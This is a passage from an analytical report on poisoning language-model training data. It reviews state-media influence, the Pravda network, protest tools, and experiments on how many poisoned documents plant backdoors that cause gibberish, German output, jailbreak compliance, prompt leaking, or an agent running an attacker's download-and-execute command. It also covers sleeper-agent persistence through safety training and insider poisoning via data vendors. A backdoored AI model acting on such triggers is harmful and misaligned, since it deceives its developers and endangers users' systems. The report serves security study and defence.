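According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *State media control generates regime-friendly chatbot responses*, researchers compared the Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public multilingual dataset derived from Common Crawl, with 530,694 newspaper articles traced to government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, a Communist Party study app. A document matched if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of these articles. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese text. Among documents that mentioned party plenums,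 the rate was 24 percent.

*How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* puts the overall rate of state-media text at about 41 times that of Chinese Wikipedia. This ratio exaggerates the difference because, as the paper explains, the Wikipedia figure counts only pages on Wikipedia's own domain, while the state-media figure counts matching text on any site.

CulturaX is not the training set of any commercial chatbot, so the team tested commercial models directly. They gave the first half of distinctive state-media phrases to five models, which Fortune (2026) identifies as Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-3.5 Instruct, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The models produced the correct second half 3 to 10 percent of the time, at least as often as they completed phrases from general web text. This is good evidence that the phrases, or copies of them, were in the training data, but it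 cannot show how much state-media material was there. Newer models completed the phrases considerably more often when the team repeated the test.

To test whether state media can change a model's answers, the researchers gave Meta's Llama 2 13B extra training on it. After as few as 6,400 documents, the model's answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80 percent of comparisons. The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems. But the extra training used a more concentrated batch of state media than a model would see if the same text were scattered through trillions of tokens, and later post-training might reduce the effect.

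The remaining studies looked at finished products. Nine people compared commercial models' answers to questions about Chinese institutions and leaders, asked in both Chinese and English, without knowing which language each answer came from. They judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable in 75.3 percent of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models gave more pro-government answers in the local language where the press was less free. State media could explain both patterns, but so could censorship, which removes critical text from the web, or the views of ordinary people who write in those languages. The researchers describe the 37-country result as correlational.

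Most of this is not data poisoning by this report's definition, because the Chinese state wrote the articles for human readers. Brandon Stewart, a co-author, told Princeton SPIA (2026) that governments' efforts to control the media can influence models "sometimes unintentionally". The commercial results still give governments a reason to do it on purpose.

### The Pravda network

Some researchers think Russia is already getting text into web training data. The Pravda network is a group of around 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, estimated in early 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. Few people visit the sites, so the organisation suggested that the articles might be meant for crawlers, and called the practice "LLM grooming".

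A chatbot can repeat an article from such a site either because the article was in its training data or because it found the article in a live web search. A developer can prevent the latter by blocking the site from search results, but text absorbed in training stays in the model's weights.

The published audits mostly provide evidence about live search. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. Some of the prompts were leading questions or requests to write misleading articles, which probably raised that rate. Seven of the ten chatbots cited Pravda articles, which suggests that they found those pages by searching.

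In *LLM grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found much lower rates. Four chatbots repeated disinformation in 5 percent of answers and referred to Pravda sites in 8 percent, mainly on subjects that reliable outlets had barely covered. They concluded that the chatbots were using whatever the search returned, and that the results did not show successful grooming. Neither audit cleanly separates the two routes. A better test would be to switch off web search and ask the models to complete distinctive Pravda phrases, as Waight and colleagues did with Chinese state media.

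### Poisoning as protest

Other people poison data openly to punish companies that take their work without permission. Nightshade, a tool from the University of Chicago, makes small changes to images so that image generators trained on them learn the wrong associations. Nepenthes, released in early 2025, traps crawlers in an endless series of generated pages and can fill those pages with nonsense. In January 2026 The Register reported on Poison Fountain, an anonymous project that supplies code containing subtle errors and asks site owners to pass it to crawlers.

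Quality filters are designed to remove pages of nonsense. Code with small mistakes should be harder to catch because it looks like much of the code already on the web. Zhang and colleagues propose another use of poisoning, as a form of copyright protection. Publishers would plant a trigger in training data and put the same trigger on their own pages, so that a chatbot that retrieves one of those pages produces gibberish. Their experiments show that small models can learn this behaviour. For language models, the public evidence on these campaigns shows what their organisers distribute, but includes no measured damage to a commercial product.

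### Documented cases

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used their first method by searching for domains that had changed owners and now served different images. They found one in Conceptual Captions 3M, owned by a domain speculator who was showing advertisements. They also checked a sample of a few thousand domains from LAION-400M, up to August 2022, and found none that looked malicious. They knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset at the time. Their search covered only image collections, so it would have missed timed Wikipedia edits and planted comments.

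Chinese state media is the best-supported case of outside influence on commercial language models. The phrase tests show that several models probably trained on it, and the Llama experiment shows that such training can shift a model's answers. Nobody has shown how much of the bias in any commercial model comes from this source. The evidence on the Pravda network is weaker, since live search can explain what the audits found. None of this evidence shows that an outsider has planted a working backdoor in a commercial model through the web, though such an attack could easily have gone unnoticed.

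## How much poisoned text a model needs, and whether the effect lasts

An outsider who gets text into a training set still needs enough of it to change the model. Researchers used to state that amount as a percentage of the training data, which would make large models safer because an attacker would have to write more text as training sets grow. For example, 0.1 percent of Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens is 36 billion tokens, far more than someone could supply by posting comments or editing Wikipedia.

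In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment that challenged this view. For one simple backdoor, the attacker needed about the same number of documents whatever the size of the model or its training set.

### The 250-document experiment

The team trained 72 language models from scratch, in sizes of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. It trained models of each size on 20 tokens of text per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest. It also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and twice that ratio. For each of the eight combinations of model size and data ratio, the team tested 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, running every trial three times.

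The poisoned documents were designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary training text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The team chose this behaviour mainly because they could measure it directly after pretraining, whereas many other backdoors, such as one that makes a model write insecure code, only show up reliably after further training.

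They measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that a language model gives to token i after reading the tokens before it. A perplexity of 100 means that a typical token had a probability of 1 in 100. The team took 300 ordinary excerpts, let each model continue them with and without the trigger, and compared the two perplexities. A rise of more than 50 already meant clearly damaged text.

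No model reliably learned the backdoor from 100 poisoned documents, but every size learned it from 250. With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity at the end of training by about 240 in the smallest models and by roughly 400 to 520 in the others. With 500, the increase was between 355 and 460 for all four sizes, so the extra documents made the backdoor more uniform across sizes but not much stronger.

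When the backdoor took effect also depended on the number of poisoned documents the model had seen. In the runs with 250 documents, the 2-billion-parameter models began to produce gibberish about 45 percent of the way through training, after roughly 110 poisoned documents. The two largest sizes began at 55 to 60 percent, after about 140 to 150, and the smallest at 75 percent, after nearly 190. This backdoor therefore seems to need between 100 and 200 poisoned documents, which fits with its failure in the runs that had only 100.

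### Count against percentage

Anthropic puts the 250 documents at roughly 420,000 tokens, or 1,680 tokens each. As a share of the largest training set, that is

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 = 0.0000016, or 0.00016 percent

The same documents made up 0.0035 percent of the 12 billion tokens used to train the 600-million-parameter models. The poisoned share was about 22 times smaller for the largest models, yet the attack worked on them at least as well. If success had depended on this share, the largest models would have needed around 5,400 documents.

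The figure of 1,680 tokens doesn't quite fit the published recipe. A thousand characters is about 250 tokens, and the random part had at most 900 tokens, so no document should have exceeded about 1,150. Perhaps the random tokens split into more tokens when the team converted them to text and back. This discrepancy affects comparisons in tokens with other studies, but not the finding about the number of documents.

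One plausible reason the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data is that the trigger never appears in the clean text. Adding clean text therefore gives the model no examples of the trigger followed by a normal sentence. The experiment did not test this explanation. If it is right, the share should matter more when ordinary documents contradict the poison, as they would a false claim about a well-known drug.

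If the number of poisoned documents matters rather than their share of the training data, an attacker doesn't need more of them as datasets grow. When a developer moves from 260 billion tokens to 36 trillion, the attacker would still need 250 documents, whereas keeping the same share would take about 35,000. The larger crawl also offers more places to put them. Anthropic nevertheless argues that the result helps defenders more than attackers. It says an attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen page into the training data, and someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. That argument assumes that one long page works as well as many short ones, which the team's other experiments give some reason to doubt.

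### How the poison is spread through training

To study the effect of timing, the team continued training Pythia 6.9B, a model that the research group EleutherAI released with saved copies from many points in its training. The planted behaviour this time was to switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-looking words. This switch is easy to measure, and the result doesn't depend much on how capable the model is.

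Training software groups text into batches and adjusts the model's weights once per batch. The team varied how many poisoned samples a batch contained and how often a poisoned batch appeared. For a given number per batch, the model needed the same total number of poisoned samples however often poisoned batches appeared. It needed more in total when each poisoned batch contained more of them.

The team hypothesizes that success depends mostly on the number of poisoned samples, but also on the number of successive gradient steps that include some poison. A hundred poisoned samples change the weights once if they are all in one batch, but a hundred times if each is in a separate batch. If so, developers' random shuffling of training data helps the attacker by spreading the poison over many steps. A single very long poisoned page would also help the attacker less than its length suggests, unless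 the software split it into pieces and shuffled them.

The team also tested whether a model that has already seen a lot of clean text is harder to poison. They took copies of Pythia saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 training batches and trained each on batches made up entirely of poison. All three had learned the backdoor well after four batches of 1,024 samples, which is around 4,100 poisoned samples but only four gradient steps. With a constant learning rate (the size of each adjustment), the amount of earlier clean text made no visible difference. With Pythia's original learning rates, the number of batches needed was about the same, though the results from the earliest copy were noisier.

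Clean training after the poisoning slowly weakened the backdoor. The team gave the latest copy five poisoned batches and then finished the original training run with clean text. The attack success rate, here the share of triggered texts that the model continued in German, fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean text, so most of the drop came early and the rest came ever more slowly. Only 995 batches remained, or about 2 billion tokens of a 300-billion-token run, so the test cannot show whether a backdoor learned early would last through the hundreds of billions of tokens that follow.

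The same clean training made the backdoor more precise. Right after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German on phrases that only resembled the trigger, but after the clean batches it almost never did. If an attacker's text arrives early in training, the resulting backdoor might be weaker but harder to find by accident. On seven standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the poisoned model scored within about one percentage point of the original.

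### Poison in fine-tuning data

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning, where an attacker needs access to data that developers usually keep private. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a Meta model already trained to refuse harmful requests, to comply with them when the trigger was present. Even when the team raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

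The researchers repeated the experiment on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's public fine-tuning service, using a backdoor that made the model answer in German. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80 percent, whether the fine-tuning data contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

The team also searched for formulas that fitted these results. For Llama they found

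success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the number of examples and β the number of poisoned ones. To keep the success rate fixed as n grows, 0.86^β × ln n must stay the same. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples multiplies ln n by 5/3, so β has to rise by ln(5/3) ÷ ln(1/0.86), or 3.4. A hundredfold increase in data thus costs the attacker between three and four more poisoned examples. The exact formulas deserve less trust than this weak dependence on n. The one for GPT-3.5 Turbo predicts 80 percent success from 32 to 37 poisoned examples, well below the 50 to 90 that the experiments needed, and the team warns that small changes to the data can produce a different equation.

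Other training choices mattered more than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 examples, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed to backdoor GPT-3.5 Turbo from 90 to 20. Poison worked best when the team spread it evenly through the training data. Poison at the start mostly failed because the clean examples that followed gradually removed the backdoor. After 100,000 clean examples, the success rate was close to zero regardless of the amount of poison. Poison at the end worked with 100 or more examples if the learning rate stayed constant, but had little effect if the rate fell towards the end of training, a schedule many developers use.

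These results make it hard to give a single number for how much poison a model needs. The number of poisoned examples needed barely depends on the size of the clean dataset, but it also depends on the behaviour the attacker chooses, and on the learning rate and the position of the poison in training, which an outsider doesn't control.

### What post-training removes

Nearly everyone uses language models that have been through post-training, so a backdoor that post-training removes is of little use to an attacker. In the 250-document experiment, the researchers measured the models straight after pretraining. They wrote that they had not assessed whether backdoors persist through realistic safety training.

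They did simulate safety training on a small scale with the German backdoor. Answering in German stood in for harmful behaviour, so the training examples paired German questions with English answers. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor, and with at least 100 its success rate was below 30 percent. For Pythia, 2,000 examples reduced the success rate almost to zero. These results are encouraging, but the examples corrected exactly the behaviour that the poison had planted. A real developer wouldn't know what that behaviour was, and general safety training might never address it.

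Zhang and colleagues tested persistence a year earlier. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from Dolma and poisoned 0.1 percent of the text. The poison was imitation chats in the formats of five well-known models. The finished model would use a different format. They then fine-tuned each model on helpful and harmless conversations and gave it preference training. They counted an attack as persistent if the finished model behaved measurably differently from an unpoisoned one.

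Three of the four attacks persisted. The gibberish backdoor was the strongest, and some of the finished models produced gibberish for every prompt that contained the trigger. Another backdoor made the model repeat the text of its prompt, which may contain a company's private instructions. The score for this attack was the share of the prompt that leaked in the best of ten attempts. In all but the smallest models, the backdoor leaked more of the prompt than a good handwritten request did from an unpoisoned model.

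The attack that used no trigger tried to change the model's preferences and beliefs, for example to make it favour HP printers over Epson or accept the claim that California is larger than Texas. The researchers made 50 product pairs and 50 factual pairs and wrote 50 questions for each pair, using 40 in the poison and keeping 10 for testing. The finished models gave the false or favoured sentence a higher probability more often than models without poison did. Graf and colleagues planted similar preferences that mostly disappeared in clean fine-tuning, but their poison consisted of short web comments rather than whole chats about each pair.

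The jailbreaking backdoor, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not measurably persist. The trigger still had an effect, making many answers incoherent. The researchers suspect that their models, which had received only 5 percent of the usual training for that design, were too weak to write a coherent harmful answer. A more capable model might have learned the intended behavior.

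This result conflicts with an earlier one. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to misbehave on a trigger, such as by writing code with security holes, and found that the backdoors survived standard safety training. The backdoors were most persistent in the larger models and in those that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Zhang and colleagues point out that Hubinger's team added all the poison after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about attackers with access to a developer's fine-tuning than about outsiders who can only post on the web. It still shows that safety training can fail to remove a firmly learned backdoor.

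Zhang and colleagues also looked for the smallest dose whose effect persisted, using only the gibberish attack. Poisoning 0.01 percent of the text worked about as well as poisoning 0.1 percent. The attack still clearly persisted at 0.001 percent (a million tokens), but not at 0.0001 percent. Those limits agree well with the later experiment, in which about 420,000 tokens worked and about 170,000 did not. But the poisoned chats were short, so a million tokens probably came from several thousand documents.

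### An agent that runs an attacker's command

A poisoned model that can act on a computer can do more serious damage than one that outputs gibberish. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoned pretraining data could make such a model run an attacker's program. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then turned them into agents that answer requests with terminal commands. The poison was meant to make the agent respond to a trigger with a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker could change the script at any time without changing the model again.

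The researchers compared two triggers. The rare one was a string of unusual punctuation marks that an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads, such as a web page. The ordinary one was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could easily occur on a computer at Anthropic. With an ordinary trigger, the victim's own request can set off the backdoor.

The poison also came in two forms. One imitated chats in which the assistant gives the malicious command, much as in the earlier work by Zhang and colleagues. The other stated the rule in ordinary prose as if it were a fact about how systems work, for example in technical documentation or a note about a software change.

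The post-training was clean and had three stages: fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, preference training on 9,369 pairs of answers and reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks. The researchers then gave each agent about 1,000 triggered prompts, 32 times each. Their headline figure counts a prompt as a success if the malicious command appeared in at least one of the 32 attempts. For the 4-billion-parameter model with prose poison in 0.1 percent of its training text, the results were these, averaged over three training runs:

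| Trigger | Prompts with a success in 32 attempts | Success per single attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (file path) | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare (punctuation string) | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The researchers defend the first measure by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for a trigger that occurs naturally, but the rate per attempt seems more relevant when the attacker has to place the trigger. The backdoor also worked repeatedly on some prompts and almost never on the rest. If every attempt with the rare trigger had an independent 1.8 percent chance of success, about 44 percent of prompts would have produced the command at least once, but only 10.5 percent did.

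Post-training hardly weakened the ordinary-trigger backdoor. The success rate in 32 attempts was 92.0 percent after fine-tuning, 91.3 percent after preference training and 92.7 percent after reinforcement learning. It had averaged only 30.2 percent straight after pretraining, because the model did not yet know the chat format. Fine-tuning taught it the format, which made the backdoor much easier to observe. A developer who tested the model only before post-training could therefore have underestimated the backdoor.

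The wording of the poison made a large difference. With the imitation chats, the same dose gave 3.2 percent for the ordinary trigger and 0.0 percent for the rare one. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean chats overwrite a response pattern more easily than something the model learned as a fact. Prose is also harder to filter because it has no telltale chat format.

No model trained without poison produced the command. The poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06 percent of attempts on similar shell tasks without the trigger. They also scored about the same as clean models on ordinary tests. At 4 billion parameters, the average score after pretraining was 58.5 percent with poison and 58.3 percent without.

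The two triggers were tested on different tasks, which may explain part of the gap between 92.7 and 10.5 percent. The prompts for the ordinary trigger were requests to set up a machine, and downloading and running a script is a natural response to some of those. For the rare trigger, the researchers deliberately excluded download and installation tasks and used jobs such as searching log files. None of the controls they describe uses the same setup requests with a different company's path, so it is unclear how far the agents reacted to the word "anthropic" and how far to setup requests in general. The backdoor would be dangerous in either case, but one that fired on any setup request would be easier to discover.

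### Small doses and complex behaviours

The 0.1 percent dose is 100 million tokens, or around 500,000 documents of 200 tokens each. If an attacker's comments reached the final dataset at the same rate as Graf and colleagues' did, the attacker would have to comment on about 385 million crawled pages to plant that many documents. The smaller doses are the realistic ones, but Hu and colleagues had enough compute for only one training run at each.

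With the rare trigger and 4 billion parameters, 50,000 poisoned documents produced a success within 32 attempts on 0.8 percent of prompts, and 2,500 documents did so on 1.4 percent. The researchers attribute the larger dose's lower rate to chance. The 1.4 percent represents 14 of 1,000 prompts, or 0.07 percent of single attempts. This is probably a real effect, since the same tasks without the trigger produced no successes, but the backdoor is very weak. The abstract gives the result at 0.0005 percent straight after the 92 percent figure, although the two come from different triggers. The full-dose run comparable to the 1.4 percent result had a success rate of 20.0 percent.

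Poisoning with 250 documents had no measurable effect in any of the five runs (0.0 percent in each), although the same number of documents reliably planted gibberish in the earlier experiment. The five runs covered both triggers at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and the ordinary trigger at 4 billion.

| Study and behaviour | Largest model | Poison in pretraining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and partners: gibberish | 13 billion parameters | 250 documents, 420,000 tokens | Worked straight after pretraining |
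| Zhang and colleagues: gibberish | 7 billion | 1 million tokens | Persisted after post-training |
| Zhang and colleagues: jailbreaking | 7 billion | 100 million tokens | No measurable loss of safety after post-training |
| Hu and colleagues: malicious command, ordinary trigger | 4 billion | 100 million tokens | 92.7% in 32 attempts, after post-training |
| Hu and colleagues: malicious command, rare trigger | 4 billion | 2,500 documents, 500,000 tokens | 1.4% in 32 attempts, after post-training, one run |
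| Hu and colleagues: malicious command, ordinary trigger | 4 billion | 250 documents, 50,000 tokens | 0.0% in 32 attempts, after post-training, one run |

A near-constant number of poisoned documents may well be enough for simple behaviours while complex ones need far more, but the studies differ in too many ways to settle this. Anthropic cautions in its own summary that the pattern might not extend to insecure code or to bypassing safety training, which earlier work had found harder to plant than gibberish. One study measured its models before post-training and the other after it. Hu and colleagues' documents were about an eighth as long, so their 2,500 documents contained about as many tokens as the earlier study's 250, and nobody has established whether the number of documents or the number of tokens matters. Hu and colleagues also tested the agent on kinds of task that the poison had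 never mentioned, which is a harder test than adding the trigger to an ordinary excerpt.

The two findings are also compatible. A behaviour could need 100,000 poisoned documents and still need only 100,000 in a training set a hundred times larger. Testing this for the agent backdoor would require varying the amount of clean text while keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed and high enough to work. The closest run in Hu and colleagues' data is a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with the rare trigger on 50,000 poisoned documents and 40 billion tokens of text, instead of 100 billion. It reached 20.8 percent, while models of the same size trained with roughly ten times as many poisoned documents in 100 billion tokens averaged 4.0 percent. Chance is a more likely explanation for this difference than a large effect of the extra clean text or the extra poison weakening the backdoor, because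 identical runs differed widely. With the ordinary trigger at 0.1 percent, the three 1.7-billion-parameter models ranged from 24.4 to 83.5 percent.

Zhang and colleagues showed that poisoned behaviour survives fine-tuning and preference training. Hu and colleagues also cite the 250-document experiment for this finding, but that October 2025 paper left realistic post-training to future work, and its simulated safety training nearly removed the backdoor. The evidence that a few hundred documents can affect a finished assistant is therefore weaker than the citation suggests. The three studies also share two authors, Nicholas Carlini and Javier Rando, so they do not confirm one another fully independently.

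Even the agent backdoor is simple in one respect, because the malicious command is a fixed string that the model can memorise. Hu and colleagues did not test a coding assistant that adds a different, subtle flaw to each program it edits. It is not known whether poisoned pretraining data could produce that behaviour.

Bouaziz et al. (2026), in *Winter Soldier*, found that a model can learn a secret that never appears in its training set, so searching the text for the trigger would not always find an attack.

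### False medical facts

In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper, Alber and colleagues studied medical data poisoning that needs no trigger. According to a review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, they replaced or added text so that 0.001 percent of the training data was medical misinformation. Harmful answers to adversarial prompts then rose by 4.8 percent, but scores on standard language tests stayed the same, so a hospital choosing a model by those scores would not have noticed the change.

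The rise is small beside the effects of the backdoors, but the two are hard to compare, because a backdoor that works half the time does nothing until someone supplies the trigger, while a slight increase in bad medical advice could reach every patient who asks. A constant number of poisoned documents also seems least likely to be enough for this kind of poisoning, because correct medical text competes with the false text and grows along with the training set. The experiment poisoned a fixed share of the data, so it doesn't show whether a constant number would be enough.

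Alber and colleagues also built a way to screen a model's answers. It uses a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that records medical concepts and the known relations between them, such as which drug treats which disease. Answers whose claims have no support in the graph are suspect. The review reports that the method caught 91.9 percent of harmful answers, with an F1 score of 85.7 percent. F1 combines the share of harmful answers caught, called recall (R), with the share of flagged answers that really were harmful, called precision (P):

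F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

The review gives the precision as 81.3 percent, but the other two numbers imply about 80.3 percent. Either way, roughly one warning in five was a false alarm. In ordinary use the proportion would probably be higher, because harmful answers should be much rarer there than in a test of poisoned models. The method doesn't require anyone to find the poison in the training data, but it does depend on the graph, which may lack new findings. Most subjects outside medicine have no comparable database of accepted facts.

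### Larger models

The largest model in these studies had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. Qwen3's training set was about 138 times larger, so 250 documents would make up roughly 0.0000012 percent of its text. The finding that a roughly constant number of poisoned documents is enough has held over a 22-fold range of data for one backdoor, and Anthropic says it is unclear how far the trend continues.

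Larger models may be easier to poison. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the ordinary-trigger backdoor succeeded on 13.1 percent of prompts in 32 attempts at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9 percent at 1.7 billion and 92.7 percent at 4 billion. All three sizes saw the same text, so the comparison isolates the effect of size better than most. The researchers expect the most capable models to be at least as vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues are less sure that size matters in general. In their tests, larger models leaked their prompts more readily but showed no clear trend for the other attacks.

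Commercial training also differs from these experiments in ways that could weaken a backdoor. The longest test in the 250-document experiment used 40 tokens per parameter, compared with about 170 for Olmo 3 32B. Many developers add a midtraining stage, and Hu and colleagues say its effect on poisoning is unknown. Post-training is also much larger. Olmo 3 Think used over 15 times as many fine-tuning examples and over 500 times as many reinforcement learning prompts as the agent experiment.

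Outsiders can't afford to test at full scale how much poisoned text a backdoor needs to survive post-training, but developers could do so during training they already plan. Zhang and colleagues propose that companies plant harmless backdoors in their large training runs, using several different amounts of poisoned text, and check which ones still work after post-training.

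## Data bought from labelling firms and expert contractors

In the fine-tuning experiments, an attacker had to add examples to data that developers normally keep private. Workers paid to write such data can already do this. Many of them work through data vendors, and most of what they produce is used in post-training.

### What developers buy

The simplest product is a ranked pair of answers for preference training, in which a worker has marked the better one. The developer often trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the standard formula for the chance that a worker prefers answer A to answer B is

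P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The language model then learns to write answers that score highly. A consistent bias in the workers' choices can therefore affect answers to prompts that no worker saw.

Developers also buy worked solutions, which a model imitates during fine-tuning, and rubrics, which are checklists for grading. A program can test whether code runs, but not whether a legal analysis has missed the main risk. *揭秘Mercor* ("Inside Mercor") (周, 2026) describes how experts at Mercor, an American vendor, break a good answer down into requirements that a grader can check one at a time. The grader may itself be a model. Mercor told Time magazine that AI graders in one of its tests agreed with human reviewers 89 percent of the time.

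The most elaborate product is a reinforcement-learning environment, a simulated workplace where a model attempts tasks and receives a score. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* describes one that pairs a copy of PowerPoint with a rubric for good slides. Mercor and the coding company Cognition built a set of tasks around broken software. For a single task, engineers wrote 500 to 1,000 lines of normal log messages and hid 10 to 20 lines of symptoms among them. They also supplied chat records, monitoring tools and a reference repair. A mistake in any of these parts could reward the wrong behaviour, and a buyer who read only the prompt and the solution would miss it.

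### The vendors

The market has grown very quickly. Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, gives 2026 revenue rates for three of the main American vendors. Forbes' *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu* ("The same suppliers work for OpenAI and China") adds a valuation for a fourth, Surge AI. The most recent figures for Surge's revenue and for Scale AI are older and come from *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article about the data trade published on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网).

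| Vendor | Latest published size | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | 614 million dollars of revenue in the first half of 2026; an annual rate of 2 billion by summer | 周; Inc. Russia |
| Surge AI | Valued at 25 billion dollars or more; revenue of about 1.2 billion in 2024 | Forbes; 虎嗅网 |
| Handshake | Annual rate of over 1 billion dollars | Inc. Russia |
| Micro1 | Annual rate of 500 million dollars | Inc. Russia |
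| AfterQuery | Annual rate of 100 million dollars | ChinaTalk |
| Scale AI | Valued at over 29 billion dollars in 2025 | 虎嗅网 |

The rates for Mercor, Handshake and Micro1 are gross, so they include money the vendors pass on to workers. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors. It also depends on a few buyers. Companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products, supplied 91 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026. In May it said more than 30,000 contractors were active each week.

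### From the vendor to the worker

An article on the Chinese news site ifeng, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), describes how a writer, identified by the pseudonym Katya, worked in this system. A recruiting company's advertisement led her to Mercor, where an AI called Melvin interviewed her by video. She signed a contract, agreed to a background check and installed monitoring software. She then joined several hundred people writing prompts, ideal answers and detailed grading criteria. Each task took several hours, and other workers reviewed the results. Managers referred to the buyer only as "the client", and Katya never learned whose model she was helping to train. Mercor suspended the project two days after she started and soon cancelled it.

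Hiding the client's identity from workers protects the developer's plans, but it also prevents a worker who notices something wrong from telling the developer directly. Working conditions can also lower quality by giving workers a reason to hurry. A contractor interviewed in bianet's *Humans in the machine* said that her client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and that she wasn't paid for work that ran over.

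Longer subcontracting chains leave less money for the people who do the work. 虎嗅网, repeating another Chinese outlet's account, describes an order for 100,000 legal, medical and coding questions and answers at 50 yuan each. The main contractor kept about 40 percent and passed the work on at 30 yuan per item. A regional subcontractor then passed it to campus agents at 12 to 15 yuan, and the students who did the work received 1.5 to 3 yuan. The people who were supposed to supply the expertise therefore received at most 6 percent of the price. The account names neither the buyer nor the contractors, so it is better evidence of how such a chain can work than of how common it is.

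Buyers in that market usually inspect 3 to 5 percent of the items. According to the same account, subcontractors did the first 5 percent carefully and used scripts to fill in the rest. A buyer could catch this by checking a random sample after delivery. Finding out who wrote an item, or with what help, is much harder because the vendor and its subcontractors hold those records.

### Poisoning by an insider

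In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan, Wallace and colleagues showed that a small amount of bad post-training data could change a model fine-tuned on many different tasks phrased as instructions. They chose an ordinary name as the trigger and added examples designed to make the model respond badly to it. As few as 100 poisoned examples made the model consistently treat the trigger as negative, or made its answers break down, across hundreds of tasks the examples had not covered. Larger models were more vulnerable. Filtering the data gave only moderate protection and made the model less accurate.

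Ranked answers were harder to poison. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Rando and Tramèr studied an attack in which a malicious worker adds a secret word to prompts and marks the more harmful answer as the better one, so that the finished model will obey any harmful request containing the word. When 0.5 percent of the answer pairs were corrupted, the reward model's accuracy at recognising harmful answers to prompts containing the word fell from 75 to 44 percent. But the language model learned the backdoor reliably only when about 5 percent were corrupted. The attacker could influence the language model's answers only through the scores they received.

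Some developers now skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the ranked pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation. This seems to remove some of the protection against poisoning. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor in a model trained with this method by corrupting 0.5 percent of the pairs, compared with at least 4 percent for methods that use a reward model. They achieved this by choosing which pairs to corrupt, which a manager with access to a whole dataset could do more easily than a single worker.

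In a preference set of 200,000 pairs, the size used for Olmo 3 Think, 5 percent would be 10,000 pairs and 0.5 percent would be 1,000. One worker might write 1,000 pairs over several months. Like the preference studies, these estimates assume that the share of poisoned pairs matters. In the later fine-tuning experiments, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share. If the same is true of ranked pairs, larger preference sets would offer no extra safety, but the preference studies described here did not test this.

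There is no publicly known case of a vendor or its workers deliberately poisoning data sold to a language-model developer. In the closest known incident, ByteDance dismissed an intern in 2024 for maliciously interfering with a model's training, but the company did not connect this to bought data. The lack of known cases is only weakly reassuring, because a successful backdoor would leave few signs and a vendor that found one would have little reason to announce it.

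There is better evidence that people with false identities have reached sensitive projects. Five former Mercor employees told Forbes (*S 22 godine osnovali startup i postali milijarderi*) that the company had suspected since November 2024 that North Korean operatives were working for it under stolen identities. Some had allegedly worked on projects for American laboratories such as Anthropic. One of the first suspects was a trusted project lead, whom Mercor dismissed after its fraud-detection systems supported the suspicion. The former employees did not accuse these workers of corrupting data, and wages alone could explain the deception. They said the suspects were among the best at programming tasks and that some worked 80 hours a week.

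A manager on Mercor's Anthropic account also hired his father and brother as "experts" and paid them hundreds of thousands of dollars in bonuses, according to former employees. He was caught because Mercor had paid contractors more than it billed the client for some projects. Someone who wanted to plant data instead of taking money would not have left that discrepancy.

### Workers who secretly use a model

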